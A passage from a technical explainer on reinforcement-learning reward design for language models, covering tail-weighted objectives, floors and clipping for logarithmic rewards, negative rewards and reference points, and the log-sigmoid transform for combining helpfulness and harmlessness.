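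One experiment tested whether the approximation approaches the exact objective. A network drew boxes around objects in photographs and was rewarded according to how well each box overlapped with the correct one. The network gave a probability for every possible box, which made it possible to compute the objective exactly. As the number of rollouts rose, TailRL's gradient aligned more closely with the exact gradient. TailRL with 16 rollouts outperformed RLOO and GRPO with 1,024 rollouts.

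A maze experiment varied how often the initial policy found a shortest path, from about 1 per cent down to 0.01 per cent. At the higher rates, TailRL, RLOO and GRPO learned about equally well. At the lowest rates, RLOO and GRPO failed to learn reliably, while TailRL succeeded with 16 rollouts per maze. At 0.01 per cent, about one in 625 groups of 16 contains a shortest path. The graded reward presumably helped here by giving partial credit for getting closer to the goal.

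In another task, models with 3 and 7 billion parameters had to click on the right part of a computer screen. Those trained with TailRL and RLOO were about equally accurate on the first attempt. The larger TailRL model needed 4 attempts to match the success rate of RLOO with 1,024, and the smaller one needed 8. A single attempt from either TailRL model succeeded more often than 1,024 attempts from GRPO, so GRPO is an unusually weak baseline in this task.

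The last experiment trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to rewrite C++ programs to run faster. An incorrect program earned zero, and a correct one earned a reward equal to its speed-up, so copying the input earned 1. Before training, 74.4 per cent of the rewrites were incorrect, 23.5 per cent were correct but no faster, and 2.1 per cent were correct and faster. Models trained with RLOO and GRPO learned to copy the input, with average rewards just below 1. The TailRL model wrote correct programs less often, but its average reward was 2.92. Over three runs per method, the best of 1,024 attempts gave an average speed-up of 7.7 for TailRL, compared with 0.98 for GRPO and 0.96 for RLOO.

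In this experiment, TailRL achieved a higher *average* reward than RLOO and GRPO, which are designed to maximise the average. Those methods had settled in a local optimum, where copying the program was safe and most attempts to improve it broke it. TailRL's extra weight on rare high rewards kept the model searching. This supports using the logarithm as an aid to optimisation, even if it isn't the goal. A user who can run only one rewritten program may still prefer a model that breaks programs less often.

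### Independent tests

Other groups have tested averaging over successes, with less consistent results. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (October 2026) compares MaxRL with REINFORCE when reinforcement learning is combined with mid-training, the stage that usually follows a model's initial training on text. In a run with a 2 per cent share of mid-training, REINFORCE was slightly more accurate in mathematics, at 24.81 per cent against 23.99. In all six settings, MaxRL had higher coverage, meaning that repeated attempts solved more of the mathematics problems, but REINFORCE predicted held-out text better and scored higher on two science tests, SciQ and ARC-Challenge.

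MaxRL's gain in coverage therefore recurs, but its gain in single-attempt accuracy does not. This gives designers a stronger reason to use MaxRL if they plan to sample many answers and check them than if they will show the user only one.

*SoftmaxGRPO* (2026) repeats the ImageNet comparison with a different estimator of the log-likelihood gradient. REINFORCE again made no meaningful progress, while the new estimator approached exact training as the number of rollouts grew. GRPO did better than REINFORCE but remained visibly further from exact training than the new estimator. These results support the underlying idea more than MaxRL's particular formula.

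Yang (2026), in *ANCORA*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to invent programming problems and solve them with formally verified code. The method divides by the mean, as MaxRL does. Yang reports that early runs showed no large or consistent difference between this and GRPO's division by the standard deviation, but the runs were not a controlled comparison, so they are weak evidence that the choice doesn't matter. Yang kept the mean because it gives the weight the theory requires.

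*ANCORA* also describes how rare successes could destabilise training. When only one of eight attempts succeeds, MaxRL gives it an advantage of +7, and the direction of the update depends heavily on that attempt. If most other groups contain no successes, the AdamW optimiser's running average keeps moving the parameters in that direction for several more steps. Yang presents this as a plausible mechanism but does not claim to have proved it.

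Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, argue against using any fixed weight throughout training. They trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 25,000 competitive programming problems and compared several rules for weighting problems by pass rate. Emphasizing hard problems made each update more informative but noisier, because fewer rollouts contributed to it. This was most useful early on, while the model was still exploring, and emphasizing problems of medium difficulty worked better later. Their method adjusts the weights according to past pass rates and the randomness of the policy's outputs. With it, the 7-billion-parameter model reached its best single-attempt accuracy 20,000 steps earlier than with the best fixed rule, and the larger model did so 2,000 steps earlier.

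## Floors and clipping

A floor is a small positive constant ε that keeps a term, or the weight computed from it, away from the singularity at zero. There are several ways to apply one, and they treat a term below ε very differently. For a term $f$ that training differentiates, the main options are:

| Repair | What replaces $\log f$ | Weight on $\nabla f$ |
|---|---|---|
| Added constant | $\log(f + \varepsilon)$ | $1/(f + \varepsilon)$ |
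| Value clamp | $\log \max(f, \varepsilon)$ | $1/f$ above ε, 0 below |
| Straight-line extension | $\log f$ above ε, $\log \varepsilon + (f - \varepsilon)/\varepsilon$ below | $1/f$ above ε, $1/\varepsilon$ below |
| Capped weight | nothing; only the gradient changes | $1/\max(f, \varepsilon)$ |

A fifth repair, norm clipping, leaves the weights alone and shortens the combined gradient $g$ if it is longer than a chosen limit $c$:

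$$g \leftarrow g \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{c}{\lVert g \rVert}\right).$$

With ε = 0.01, the weights are as follows.

| | $f = 0.001$ | $f = 0.01$ | $f = 0.1$ | $f = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact logarithm | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 2 |
| Added constant | 90.9 | 50 | 9.1 | 1.96 |
| Value clamp | 0 | 0 or 100 | 10 | 2 |
| Straight-line extension | 100 | 100 | 10 | 2 |
| Capped weight | 100 | 100 | 10 | 2 |
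| Norm clipping | 1,000 × s | 100 × s | 10 × s | 2 × s |

The factor $s$ in the last row is the same for every term in the batch. The value clamp is not differentiable at exactly ε, so the weight there depends on the software's convention.

### The value clamp stops the worst term from learning

Suppose the chat assistant averages 0.001 for helpfulness and 0.9 for harmlessness, and the designer clamps both at 0.01. The weights are then 0 for helpfulness and 1.11 for harmlessness. Helpfulness most needs to improve, but it has no influence on the update, whereas a plain sum would give it a weight of 1. A change that raises harmlessness slightly and lowers helpfulness to zero increases the clamped objective. Helpfulness can recover only if a change aimed at harmlessness happens to raise it too.

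The clamp also creates a false optimum at $x = 0$. For the earlier terms $f_1 = x$ and $f_2 = 10(1-x)$, the log-sum is largest at $x = 0.5$. Below $x = \varepsilon$, however, the clamped objective depends only on $f_2$, so gradient ascent from there moves $x$ down to 0.

Debian's *logit_op.cc*, a source file from a neural-network library, clamps $x$ to the range from ε to 1 − ε before computing $\log(x/(1-x))$. The default ε is $10^{-6}$. The code sets the gradient to zero whenever the original $x$ was outside that range.

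### The straight line and the capped weight

The straight-line extension continues the logarithm below ε along its tangent, whose slope is $1/\varepsilon$. The capped weight is also $1/\varepsilon$ there, so the two repairs produce identical updates and differ only in the objective value that a training log would show. Capping the weight therefore amounts to maximising a specific concave function, which is defined even at zero and below.

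If every term is at least ε at the log-sum's optimum, the extension doesn't move that optimum, because the gradient there is unchanged. When the set of possible values is convex, no other point can be better, because the extended objective is concave.

Training can still overshoot with capped weights if the step size is too large. In the earlier overshooting example, $\log x + \log(1-x)$, a step size of 0.01 took $x$ from 0.001 to about 9.99. With the weights capped at 100, the same step ends at 0.991, inside the domain. But $1-x$ is then below the floor, and the next step returns $x$ to about 0.001. Training settles into a cycle between roughly 0.005 and 0.995 instead of approaching the maximum at 0.5. The curvature just above ε is still $-1/\varepsilon^2$, or −10,000, so the largest reliable step size is about $2\varepsilon^2 = 0.0002$. With that step size, no step is longer than 0.02,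 wherever training starts, and $x$ climbs from 0.001 to above 0.4 in about 700 steps. With the exact logarithm, the same step size would move $x$ by 2 from $x = 0.0001$.

The extension comes from work on constraints. Kervadec, Dolz and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Deep Networks*, trained networks to outline objects in images, using constraints such as a permitted range for the object's size. A logarithmic barrier would add $-\frac{1}{t}\log f$ to the loss for each constraint, where $f$ is the remaining margin and $t$ controls how sharp the barrier is. The barrier is undefined when the network violates a constraint, as an untrained network usually does, and finding a starting network that satisfies them all is a hard problem in itself. They therefore continued the barrier as a straight line once the margin falls below $1/t^2$. In the notation used here, $\varepsilon = 1/t^2$, and the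 weight on each margin is

$$\frac{1}{t f} \quad \text{for } f \ge \frac{1}{t^2}, \qquad t \quad \text{otherwise}.$$

The paper raises $t$ in stages during training, so the floor shrinks as the network improves. Going from $t = 5$ to $t = 10$ lowers ε from 0.04 to 0.01 and raises the cap from 5 to 10. The paper describes the extended function as twice differentiable, but by its own formula the second derivative drops from $t^3$ to zero at the join. The gradient is still continuous, which is what gradient descent needs.

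On prostate scans, with many competing constraints derived from a box around the organ, the method reached a Dice score (overlap with the correct outline, from 0 to 1) of 0.813. A quadratic penalty and two methods that learn a multiplier for each constraint all scored zero. With a single constraint on size and a few labelled dots per image, the gap was much smaller, at 0.823 against 0.790 for the best alternative. Kervadec and colleagues explain that a penalty has no gradient while its constraint holds, so nothing stops an update for one constraint from breaking another. The logarithm has a gradient that pushes away from the limit before it is reached. These comparisons support the barrier as a whole, but they do not compare the straight line with an added constant or a value clamp. Two later segmentation papers, *Bounding boxes for weakly supervised segmentation* (2020) and *Beyond pixel-wise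 supervision for segmentation* (2021), use the same extension and also increase $t$ over time.

### When the logarithm did not need a floor

Capping the weight makes sense only if the gradient of $\log f$ explodes. It doesn't explode when a sigmoid or softmax produces $f$, and a floor then brings back the vanishing gradient that the logarithm had removed. If $f = \mathrm{sigmoid}(z)$, capping the weight at 100 lowers the slope of $\log f$ in $z$ from about 1 to 0.1 at $f = 0.001$, and to 0.0001 at $f = 10^{-6}$. When $f$ is far below $\varepsilon$, the added constant and the straight line both give a gradient of about $\nabla f/\varepsilon$, which is the plain sum's gradient scaled by $1/\varepsilon$.

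When a reward is the sigmoid of $z$, it is better to compute its logarithm directly as $-\log(1 + e^{-z})$, which is finite for any finite $z$ and needs no floor. Similarly, the log-probability of a long reference answer is better computed by adding the log-probabilities of its tokens. The sum might be −129, which corresponds to a probability of about $10^{-56}$. A floor of $10^{-12}$ on the probability would hide any change in such an answer.

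### Clipping the norm of the gradient

Norm clipping shortens a step without changing its direction, so a term that dominates the gradient still dominates after clipping. Clipping also fails when a reward is exactly zero, because the weight is infinite and the clipping factor is zero, so their product is undefined.

Over many batches, however, clipping changes the average direction. Suppose one batch in 100 contains a term near zero and has a gradient of length 1,000, while the others have gradients of length 1. Without clipping, that batch accounts for 91 per cent of the total length of the updates. With a limit of 1, it accounts for 1 per cent. If the term was small because of a sampling accident, clipping has removed noise, but if it really is the weakest term, clipping has removed most of the extra weight that the log-sum was supposed to give it.

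### Clamping a sampled reward

A clamp is much less harmful when the term is a grader's mark on a single response, because training never takes the gradient of the mark. With a reward of $\log \max(r, \varepsilon)$ and ε = 0.01, responses marked 0.001 and 0.00001 both get −4.61. The clamp removes the difference between them, but training still makes both less likely relative to a response marked 0.5.

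This can improve the comparison among the better responses. In an earlier example with group normalisation, one of four responses had a harmlessness of 0.000001, and its very low logarithm left the other three with nearly equal advantages. The table shows how clamping harmlessness changes those advantages.

| Helpfulness | Harmlessness | No clamp | Clamp at 0.01 | Clamp at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
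| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 0.7 | 0.000001 | −1.73 | −1.72 | −1.69 |

The harmful response receives about the same penalty in every column, but the gap between responses with helpfulness scores of 0.9 and 0.5 grows from 0.10 to 0.61.

Clamping the logarithm can reinforce harmful responses when every response in a group is harmful. If harmlessness is zero throughout the group, a product reward gives no signal. A clamped logarithm adds the same constant to every response's reward, so only helpfulness distinguishes them. If the helpfulness scores are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the most helpful response gets a normalised advantage of 1.14, and training makes it more common even though it is harmful. That is sensible if harmlessness will soon improve by other means. A designer who wants a strict AND can skip such groups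 or give all their responses a negative reward without normalising it.

### An added constant moves the optimum

Adding ε inside the logarithm has the advantage of a smooth formula that works at $f = 0$, and the worst term keeps a large weight. But it changes the objective everywhere, including where the terms are large. For two terms,

$$(f_1 + \varepsilon)(f_2 + \varepsilon) = f_1 f_2 + \varepsilon (f_1 + f_2) + \varepsilon^2.$$

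Maximising the log-sum with an added constant ε is therefore the same as maximising the product plus ε times the plain sum. Of the three policies in the first table, the middling one ranks first until ε reaches about 1.08. Above that, the policy that complies with nearly everything ranks first, as it does under the plain sum.

With $f_1 = x$ and $f_2 = 10(1-x)$, the derivative of the new objective is zero when

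$$\frac{1}{x + \varepsilon} = \frac{10}{10(1-x) + \varepsilon},$$

which gives $x = 0.5 - 0.45\varepsilon$. From $\varepsilon = 10/9$ onwards the best choice is $x = 0$, the corner that the plain sum picks. The table compares the best $x$ under three of the repairs.

| ε | Added constant | Value clamp | Straight-line extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.4955 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
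| 0.1 | 0.455 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.275 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 10/9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the clamp, the optimum jumps from $x = 0.5$ to $x = 0$ when ε passes 0.25, because the clamped product at $x = 0$ is $10\varepsilon$, which then exceeds the product of 2.5 at $x = 0.5$. With the straight-line extension, the optimum stays correctly at $x = 0.5$ until ε exceeds 0.5, the smaller of the two terms at that point.

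When ε is much larger than the terms, $\log(f + \varepsilon)$ is approximately $\log \varepsilon + f/\varepsilon$, a straight line in $f$, so the sum of logarithms behaves like a plain sum, apart from a constant and a change of scale. This change happens gradually as ε grows. With helpfulness at 0.1 and harmlessness at 0.9, the exact logarithm weights helpfulness 9 times as heavily as harmlessness. The ratio falls to 8.3 when ε is 0.01, 5 when it is 0.1, 1.7 when it is 1, and 1.1 when it is 10.

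Invariance to scale goes too. If a term is multiplied by $c$, its contribution to the gradient becomes

$$\frac{c\, \nabla f}{c f + \varepsilon} = \frac{\nabla f}{f + \varepsilon/c},$$

so marking helpfulness out of 10 instead of out of 1 has the same effect as dividing its ε by 10. A single ε for all terms therefore favours the terms with larger numbers, which is why the optimum in the example moves towards $f_2$. Giving each term a constant in proportion to its own range, here ε and 10ε, would leave the optimum at $x = 0.5$. The clamp and the straight-line extension also depend on units, but only for terms below the floor.

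### Constants in GFlowNets

An added constant does not always move the optimum. *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (2021) introduced the GFlowNet, a model that builds an object step by step and learns to produce each finished object with a probability proportional to its reward, instead of looking only for the best one. Training treats probability as a flow through a network of partly built objects. The flow into each one must equal the flow out of it, and the flow into a finished object must equal its reward. The loss is the square of

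$$\log(\varepsilon + \text{inflow}) - \log(\varepsilon + \text{outflow}).$$

The same constant ε appears on both sides, so the difference is zero exactly when the flows match, whatever ε is. The constant changes only how much each mismatch adds to the loss. When the outflow is twice the inflow, the loss without ε is 0.48 at any scale. With ε = 0.01, it is 0.47 for flows of 1 and 2 but 0.008 for flows of 0.001 and 0.002. The 2021 experiments used an ε close to the smallest value the reward can take, so that few real rewards fall into the range where errors add little to the loss.

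*GFlowNet Foundations* (2021) gives the same loss with the constant named δ. *Learning GFlowNets from partial episodes for improved convergence and stability* (2022) notes that the constant can safely be zero if the model can only output strictly positive flows, as when it outputs their logarithms.

The choice matters more if the reward is random. *Distributional GFlowNets with Quantile Flows* (2023) shows that the squared difference of logarithms then fits the average of $\log R$, so the model samples each object in proportion to $\exp(\mathbb{E}[\log R])$. This severely penalizes occasional low rewards. An object that earns 1 half of the time and 0 otherwise has an average reward of 0.5. If the designer adds ε to every reward to avoid taking the logarithm of 0, the model instead samples this object in proportion to about $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, which is 0.1 for ε = 0.01 and 0.01 for ε = 0.0001.

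Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *SkillFlow*, apply the idea to a language model that directs other software through multi-step tasks and draws on a library of written tips. In May 2026 they proposed training it to sample each sequence of actions with probability proportional to

$$\big(R + \varepsilon_{\min}\big)^{\beta},$$

where $R$ is between 0 and 1 and β controls how strongly the model prefers high rewards. Many of the rewards are exact-match or pass/fail scores, so a failed attempt often has $R = 0$, and the loss, which contains $\beta \log R$, would be infinite without the constant. They prove that adding it preserves the order of the rewards, and that for β of at least 1 it changes the target for any one sequence by an amount roughly proportional to $\varepsilon_{\min}$, which they call negligible.

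The bound applies to each sequence separately, but failing sequences can vastly outnumber successful ones. Suppose there are 1,000 failing sequences for each successful one, ε is 0.01 and β is 1. The failing sequences then have a combined weight of 10 in the target and the successful one has a weight of 1.01, so a model that fitted the target perfectly would succeed only 9 per cent of the time. With β = 2, it would succeed 91 per cent of the time. A safe value of $\varepsilon_{\min}$ therefore depends on β and on how common failure is.

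SkillFlow scored higher than GRPO on all 14 benchmarks in the paper. The ablation replaces the flow loss with GRPO and removes other components one by one, but it does not vary $\varepsilon_{\min}$, so it provides no evidence about how large the constant should be.

### Clamps in software libraries

Many programmers meet a floor first in binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for yes-or-no predictions. If the model predicts "yes" with probability $x$ and the truth $y$ is 1 or 0, the loss is

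$$-\big[\,y \log x + (1-y)\log(1-x)\,\big].$$

A confident mistake can make one of the logarithms infinite. *BCELoss*, PyTorch's reference page for this loss, says the code replaces any logarithm below −100 with −100 to avoid multiplying an infinite logarithm by zero, which is undefined, and to keep infinite terms out of the gradient. A logarithm of −100 corresponds to a probability of about $4 \times 10^{-44}$, near the smallest positive value a 32-bit floating-point number can hold, so in practice the clamp affects little except exact zeros.

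Clamping $\log x$ at −100 gives the same loss as clamping $x$ at $e^{-100}$, and ordinary differentiation would give a gradient of zero below the clamp. But PyTorch computes the gradient with a separate formula, according to a reply in the forum thread *Own BCELoss implementation gradients deviate slightly from pytorch version*. For a prediction $x$ and label $y$, the exact derivative is $-(y-x)/(x - x^2)$. One implementation replaces the denominator with $\max(x - x^2, \varepsilon)$, and another adds ε to each of the denominator's two factors. If the reply is right, the clamp limits the reported loss, but training uses a gradient with a capped weight, so a prediction of exactly 0 for a true "yes" still gets a strong push upwards. The cap may be very high, since an ε of $10^{-12}$ would allow a weight of a trillion.

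A hand-written loss can fail if the code takes the logarithm first and then clamps the result, for example at −100. At $x = 0$, the chain rule multiplies the clamp's slope, 0, by the logarithm's slope, which is infinite. The loss is a finite 100, but its gradient is "not a number" (NaN), and so is every parameter updated with it. A user in *Custom loss function causes loss to go NaN after certain epochs* found that a clamp at −100 after the logarithm did not remove the error, and a reply suggested adding a small constant inside the logarithm instead. Deniz, in *Binary Cross Entropy as custom loss returns nan after a few epochs*, describes a similar failure, also with a clamp after the logarithm, though the cause may be different.

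Clamping $x$ before taking the logarithm replaces the undefined gradient with zero. *BCE loss*, Antoni's code change for the Aidge library, instead adds ε inside each logarithm and to the matching factors in the gradient's denominator. This keeps the logarithms finite and the gradient finite and non-zero.

### Choosing ε

For a differentiated term whose gradient can explode, the best default is usually the straight-line extension, or equivalently the capped weight. The worst term still gets a useful gradient, and the optimum doesn't change if ε is small enough.

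The first is the noise in the estimate of the term, which sets a lower limit on ε. If helpfulness marks have a standard deviation of 0.1 and a batch has 64 rollouts, the standard error of the average is 0.0125. Estimates of 0.001 and 0.01 are then indistinguishable, and a tenfold difference in their weights would be noise. By the earlier expansion for the plug-in estimate, a term whose true average is $k$ standard errors above zero has a weight too large by a fraction of about $1/k^2$. Setting ε at three standard errors, 0.0375, keeps this bias to about 11 per cent for terms above the floor. For a single mark from a grader, the relevant noise is the grader's error. If a harm classifier's outputs below 0.01 are unreliable, the floor should be at least 0.01.

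ε should be no larger than the smallest value the designer considers meaningful. For example, if an average helpfulness of 0.01 is worse than 0.02, and the difference should get the logarithm's full weight, ε should not exceed 0.01. ε should also be well below the level each term is likely to reach by the end of training, especially when ε is an added constant, because it then shifts the optimum in proportion to its size.

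The two limits can conflict. In this example, the floor based on noise is 0.0375 and the floor based on meaning is 0.01. Lowering ε would not resolve the conflict, because the extra weight would mostly reflect sampling error. Reducing three standard errors to 0.01 takes 900 rollouts per batch instead of 64. Averaging the estimate over several recent batches needs fewer rollouts per batch, but the average lags behind the policy.

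For pass rates, the smallest non-zero estimate from $N$ rollouts is $1/N$, so a floor $\varepsilon$ below this has no effect on any group that contains a success. GracefulRL adds 1 to the count of successes, which with 32 rollouts is equivalent to adding 1/32, or about 0.03, to the pass rate. In its maze experiments, the best constant to add fell as training went on. Kervadec and colleagues similarly lower their floor in stages. A designer can do the same and record how often each term is below its floor. If a term is below it for most of training, its weight during that time is a constant $1/\varepsilon$, which is in effect a fixed weight in a plain sum.

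## Negative rewards and the choice of zero

A floor helps when a term is usually positive and occasionally zero. But many rewards used to train language models are often negative, and a value clamp at 0.01 would make all the negative scores equal. To multiply such rewards, the designer has to choose which level of each one counts as zero, called the term's *reference point*. Moving the reference point can change which policy is best.

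### Where negative rewards come from

In most language-model training, the grader is itself a trained model. It learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, together with a label for the response that a person preferred. The usual *Bradley–Terry model* converts two scores into a probability of preference:

$$\Pr(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \sigma\big(r(x, y) - r(x, y')\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. Only the difference between the scores matters. Adding 5 to the scores of all responses to a prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged, so the data cannot determine which score should be zero. The zero may also correspond to a different quality for each prompt, and a score of −2 need not mean a bad response.

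When rewards are summed, the choice of zero has no effect, because a constant added to the reward of every response to a prompt disappears when the algorithm subtracts a baseline. Subtracting a baseline does not remove a constant added to one of the rewards in a product.

Group normalisation also makes every below-average reward negative, as *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) notes. If the rewards are spread symmetrically, half of the group will be negative. A designer who standardises helpfulness and harmlessness separately and then multiplies them will therefore often multiply two negative numbers.

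### What goes wrong in a product

Suppose a reward model scores four responses from the chat assistant.

| Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| −2 | −3 | −5 | 6 |
| 1 | −3 | −2 | −3 |
| 2 | −3 | −1 | −6 |

The response that is bad in both respects has the largest product, because $(-2)(-3) = 6$. The last two rows have the same harmlessness, but the more helpful response has the lower product.

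The gradient has the same fault, because the product weights each term's gradient by the other term's value. When $f_2$ is negative, training therefore pushes $f_1$ down. At helpfulness 1 and harmlessness −3, training raises harmlessness but lowers helpfulness. If each term has its own parameter, helpfulness at first falls three times as fast as harmlessness rises, so helpfulness reaches zero first. Once helpfulness is also negative, training lowers both terms and the product grows without limit.

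The log-sum is undefined if any term is negative, so *Balancing Act* (2024), which uses generalised means to choose between reward functions, defines those means only for strictly positive scores. Using $\log |f|$ instead would give negative terms a defined value, but training would push them further down, because the slope of $\log |f|$ is $1/f$, which is negative when $f$ is negative.

### Maps to positive values

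The usual fix for negative rewards is to pass each reward through an increasing function $g$ with positive values and maximise $\sum_i \log g(r_i)$. The slope of $\log g(r)$ is $g'(r)/g(r)$. If training differentiates $r_i$, this slope is the weight on its gradient. If $r_i is a score on one response, the slope is the extra combined reward per unit of score for a small improvement.

| Map $g(r)$ | Slope of $\log g(r)$ | $r = -6$ | $r = -3$ | $r = 0$ | $r = 3$ |
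|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift, $r + 4$ | $1/(r+4)$ | undefined | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Exponential, $e^r$ | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Softplus, $\log(1 + e^r)$ | $\sigma(r)/\log(1+e^r)$ | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| Sigmoid, $\sigma(r)$ | $1 - \sigma(r)$ | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

Adding a constant to a reward makes its weight the inverse of its distance from the reference point. Suppose helpfulness is 1 and harmlessness is 2. With both reference points at 0, the weights are 1 and 0.5, so helpfulness counts as the weaker term. If the designer moves the reference point for harmlessness to 1.9, its distance from that point falls to 0.1 and its weight rises to 10. Harmlessness now counts as nearly failed, although the assistant's behaviour hasn't changed.

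In Nash's bargaining problem, the reference point is each player's *disagreement point*, which *S2T-RLHF* (2026) defines as the utility the player receives if there is no deal. The closest equivalent for a language model would be the model's average score before training. But training starts from that model, so every gain would start at zero, where the logarithm is undefined.

A much lower reference point avoids the problem but flattens the logarithm, as adding a large constant does. *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes this flattening in an algorithm that learns values on a logarithmic scale. Adding a constant to allow negative rewards defeated the purpose of the logarithm, so the algorithm splits each reward into a positive and a negative part and handles them separately.

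The sampled outputs can also set the zero. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026) trains a shopping app's recommender to arrange whole pages of products, videos and advertisements. For each request it samples 32 pages and scores them for clicks, orders, sales value and repeat purchases. It exponentiates the first three scores, which the reward model outputs on an unbounded scale. For each objective it then subtracts the group's lowest score, divides by the group's range and applies a floor of 0.0001. Finally, it takes a weighted geometric mean across the objectives. Adding a constant to all the group's raw scores for one of the first three objectives multiplies their exponentials by the same factor, which the division cancels, so the reward model's lack of a fixed zero doesn't affect the result.

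The drawback is that the worst page in each group counts as a near-total failure, however good it is. Click scores of 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.93 become 0.0001, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. With equal weights on the four objectives, the floor multiplies the first page's reward by $0.0001^{1/4} = 0.1$. The trained recommender improved the sales score by an estimated 0.287 relative to the existing system, according to its reward models, compared with 0.206 for GRPO. Each estimate had a standard deviation of about 0.06 between days. Another baseline, GDPO, did better on clicks. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the choice of zero.

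Penalties are easier to convert, because having nothing to penalise is a natural starting level. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) rewards good reasoning and penalises four kinds of low-value step. If $r_k$ is the fraction of steps of kind $k$, the reward contains the factor $1 - \lambda_k r_k$, with every $\lambda_k$ below 1. Each factor is 1 when there are no steps of that kind and is always positive, so no single kind can reduce the reward to zero. With $\lambda_k = 0.5$, a response made up entirely of low-value steps of kind $k$ loses only half of its reward.

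Exponentiating the rewards makes them all positive, but because $\log e^r = r$, the sum of their logarithms is just the sum of the original rewards. Every slope is then 1, so there is no longer any pressure towards balance. *OneTrans-GSR* regains some of that pressure only by subtracting the group's minimum after exponentiating.

The order of averaging matters here too. If the designer exponentiates each sample, averages, and then takes the logarithm, the objective becomes $\log \mathbb{E}[e^r]$, which favours policies with more variable rewards. A policy whose reward is always 0 has an objective value of 0, while one whose reward is 2 or −2 with equal chance has a value of about 1.33.

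**Softplus and sigmoid.** Both maps are positive for every score, and the slope of their logarithms never exceeds 1. For high scores, softplus is close to $r$, so its weight falls like $1/r$ and the objective still responds roughly to percentage gains. The sigmoid levels off at 1, and its weight falls like $e^{-r}$. With one reward at −3 and another at 3, the weight on the lower reward is about 3 times the weight on the higher one under softplus, and about 20 times under the sigmoid.

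When both rewards are far below the reference point, the sigmoid does little to balance them. At −6 and −3, the weights are 1.00 and 0.95, so training behaves almost as it would on the plain sum. The sigmoid's bounded slope prevents the gradient from exploding near zero, but it also removes the extreme emphasis on the worst term. To get balance from a sigmoid, the designer has to set the reference points within reach of at least one term.

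### The log-sigmoid transform

A different line of reasoning leads to the logarithm of a sigmoid. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, ask which transformation of a reward is right if the goal is to produce responses that people would call good. The usual training objective for a language model is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[u(x, y)] - \gamma\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

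where $u$ is the reward used in training, $\pi_0$ is the original model, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $\gamma$ sets the penalty for moving away from $\pi_0$. The best policy for this objective is known to be

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{u(x,y)/\gamma}.$$

Let $G$ be the event that a response is good. For $\gamma = 1$, the aim is to sample from the original model's responses conditional on $G$. By Bayes' rule, that distribution is proportional to $\pi_0(y \mid x) \Pr(G \mid x, y)$. The two expressions match if $u = \log \Pr(G \mid x, y)$. For other values of $\gamma$, the same $u$ raises $\Pr(G \mid x, y)$ to the power $1/\gamma$.

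Wang and colleagues call a response good if a person would prefer it to a reference response to the same prompt. If $r_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)$ is the reference response's score, the Bradley–Terry model gives the probability $\sigma(r - r_{\mathrm{ref}})$, so the transformed reward is

$$u(x, y) = \log \sigma\big(r(x, y) - r_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\big).$$

An unknown constant added to every score for a prompt now cancels, because it shifts the response's score and the reference equally. The slope is $1 - \sigma(r - r_{\mathrm{ref}})$, the estimated probability that the response is not good. It is close to 1 when $r$ is far below the reference, 0.5 when they are equal, and close to 0 when $r$ is far above the reference.

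The low slope above the reference matters even with one reward. Suppose two responses beat an already good reference with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999. A person would hardly notice the difference, and the reward model probably cannot measure it reliably. Training on the raw score with $\gamma = 1$ multiplies the relative probability of the better response by about 10, compared with 1.01 when the transform is used.

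With several properties, the assistant should be good on all of them. Each transformed reward is the logarithm of a probability, so adding the transformed rewards multiplies the probabilities:

$$\sum_i \log \sigma(r_i - r_{i,\mathrm{ref}}) = \log \prod_i \Pr(G_i \mid x, y).$$

This is a log-sum objective whose terms are probabilities between 0 and 1. It is also the log-probability that the response is good on every property, if the judgements are independent.

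Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect with two responses. One has a probability of 0.9 of beating the references on each of two properties, while the other has probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99. The raw rewards sum to the same value for both responses, but the products of the probabilities are 0.81 and 0.4455, so training with $\gamma = 1$ multiplies the probability of the balanced response relative to the other by about 1.8.

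This tie is exact because adding raw rewards multiplies the *odds*, $p/(1-p)$, whose logarithm is the raw difference $r - r_{\mathrm{ref}}$. A probability of 0.9 has odds of 9, and $9 \times 9 = 81$. Probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99 have odds of $9/11$ and 99, whose product is also 81. Odds have no upper limit, so a near-certain success on one property can make up for a likely failure on the other. If we multiply probabilities instead, raising 0.99 further can increase the product by at most about 1 per cent, because a probability cannot exceed 1.

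The independence assumption requires only that, for a given prompt and response, a rater's judgement on one property carries no information about their judgement on the other. Helpful responses can still be more harmful in general. The assumption can fail if some raters are lenient about everything. Suppose half of the raters call a response helpful and half call it harmless. The formula gives a probability of 0.25 that a rater calls it both. If the same lenient raters approve on both counts, the true figure is 0.5, and if the two groups do not overlap, it is zero. Separate reward models cannot be used to tell which case applies, because each one predicts only one judgement.

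### Experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness

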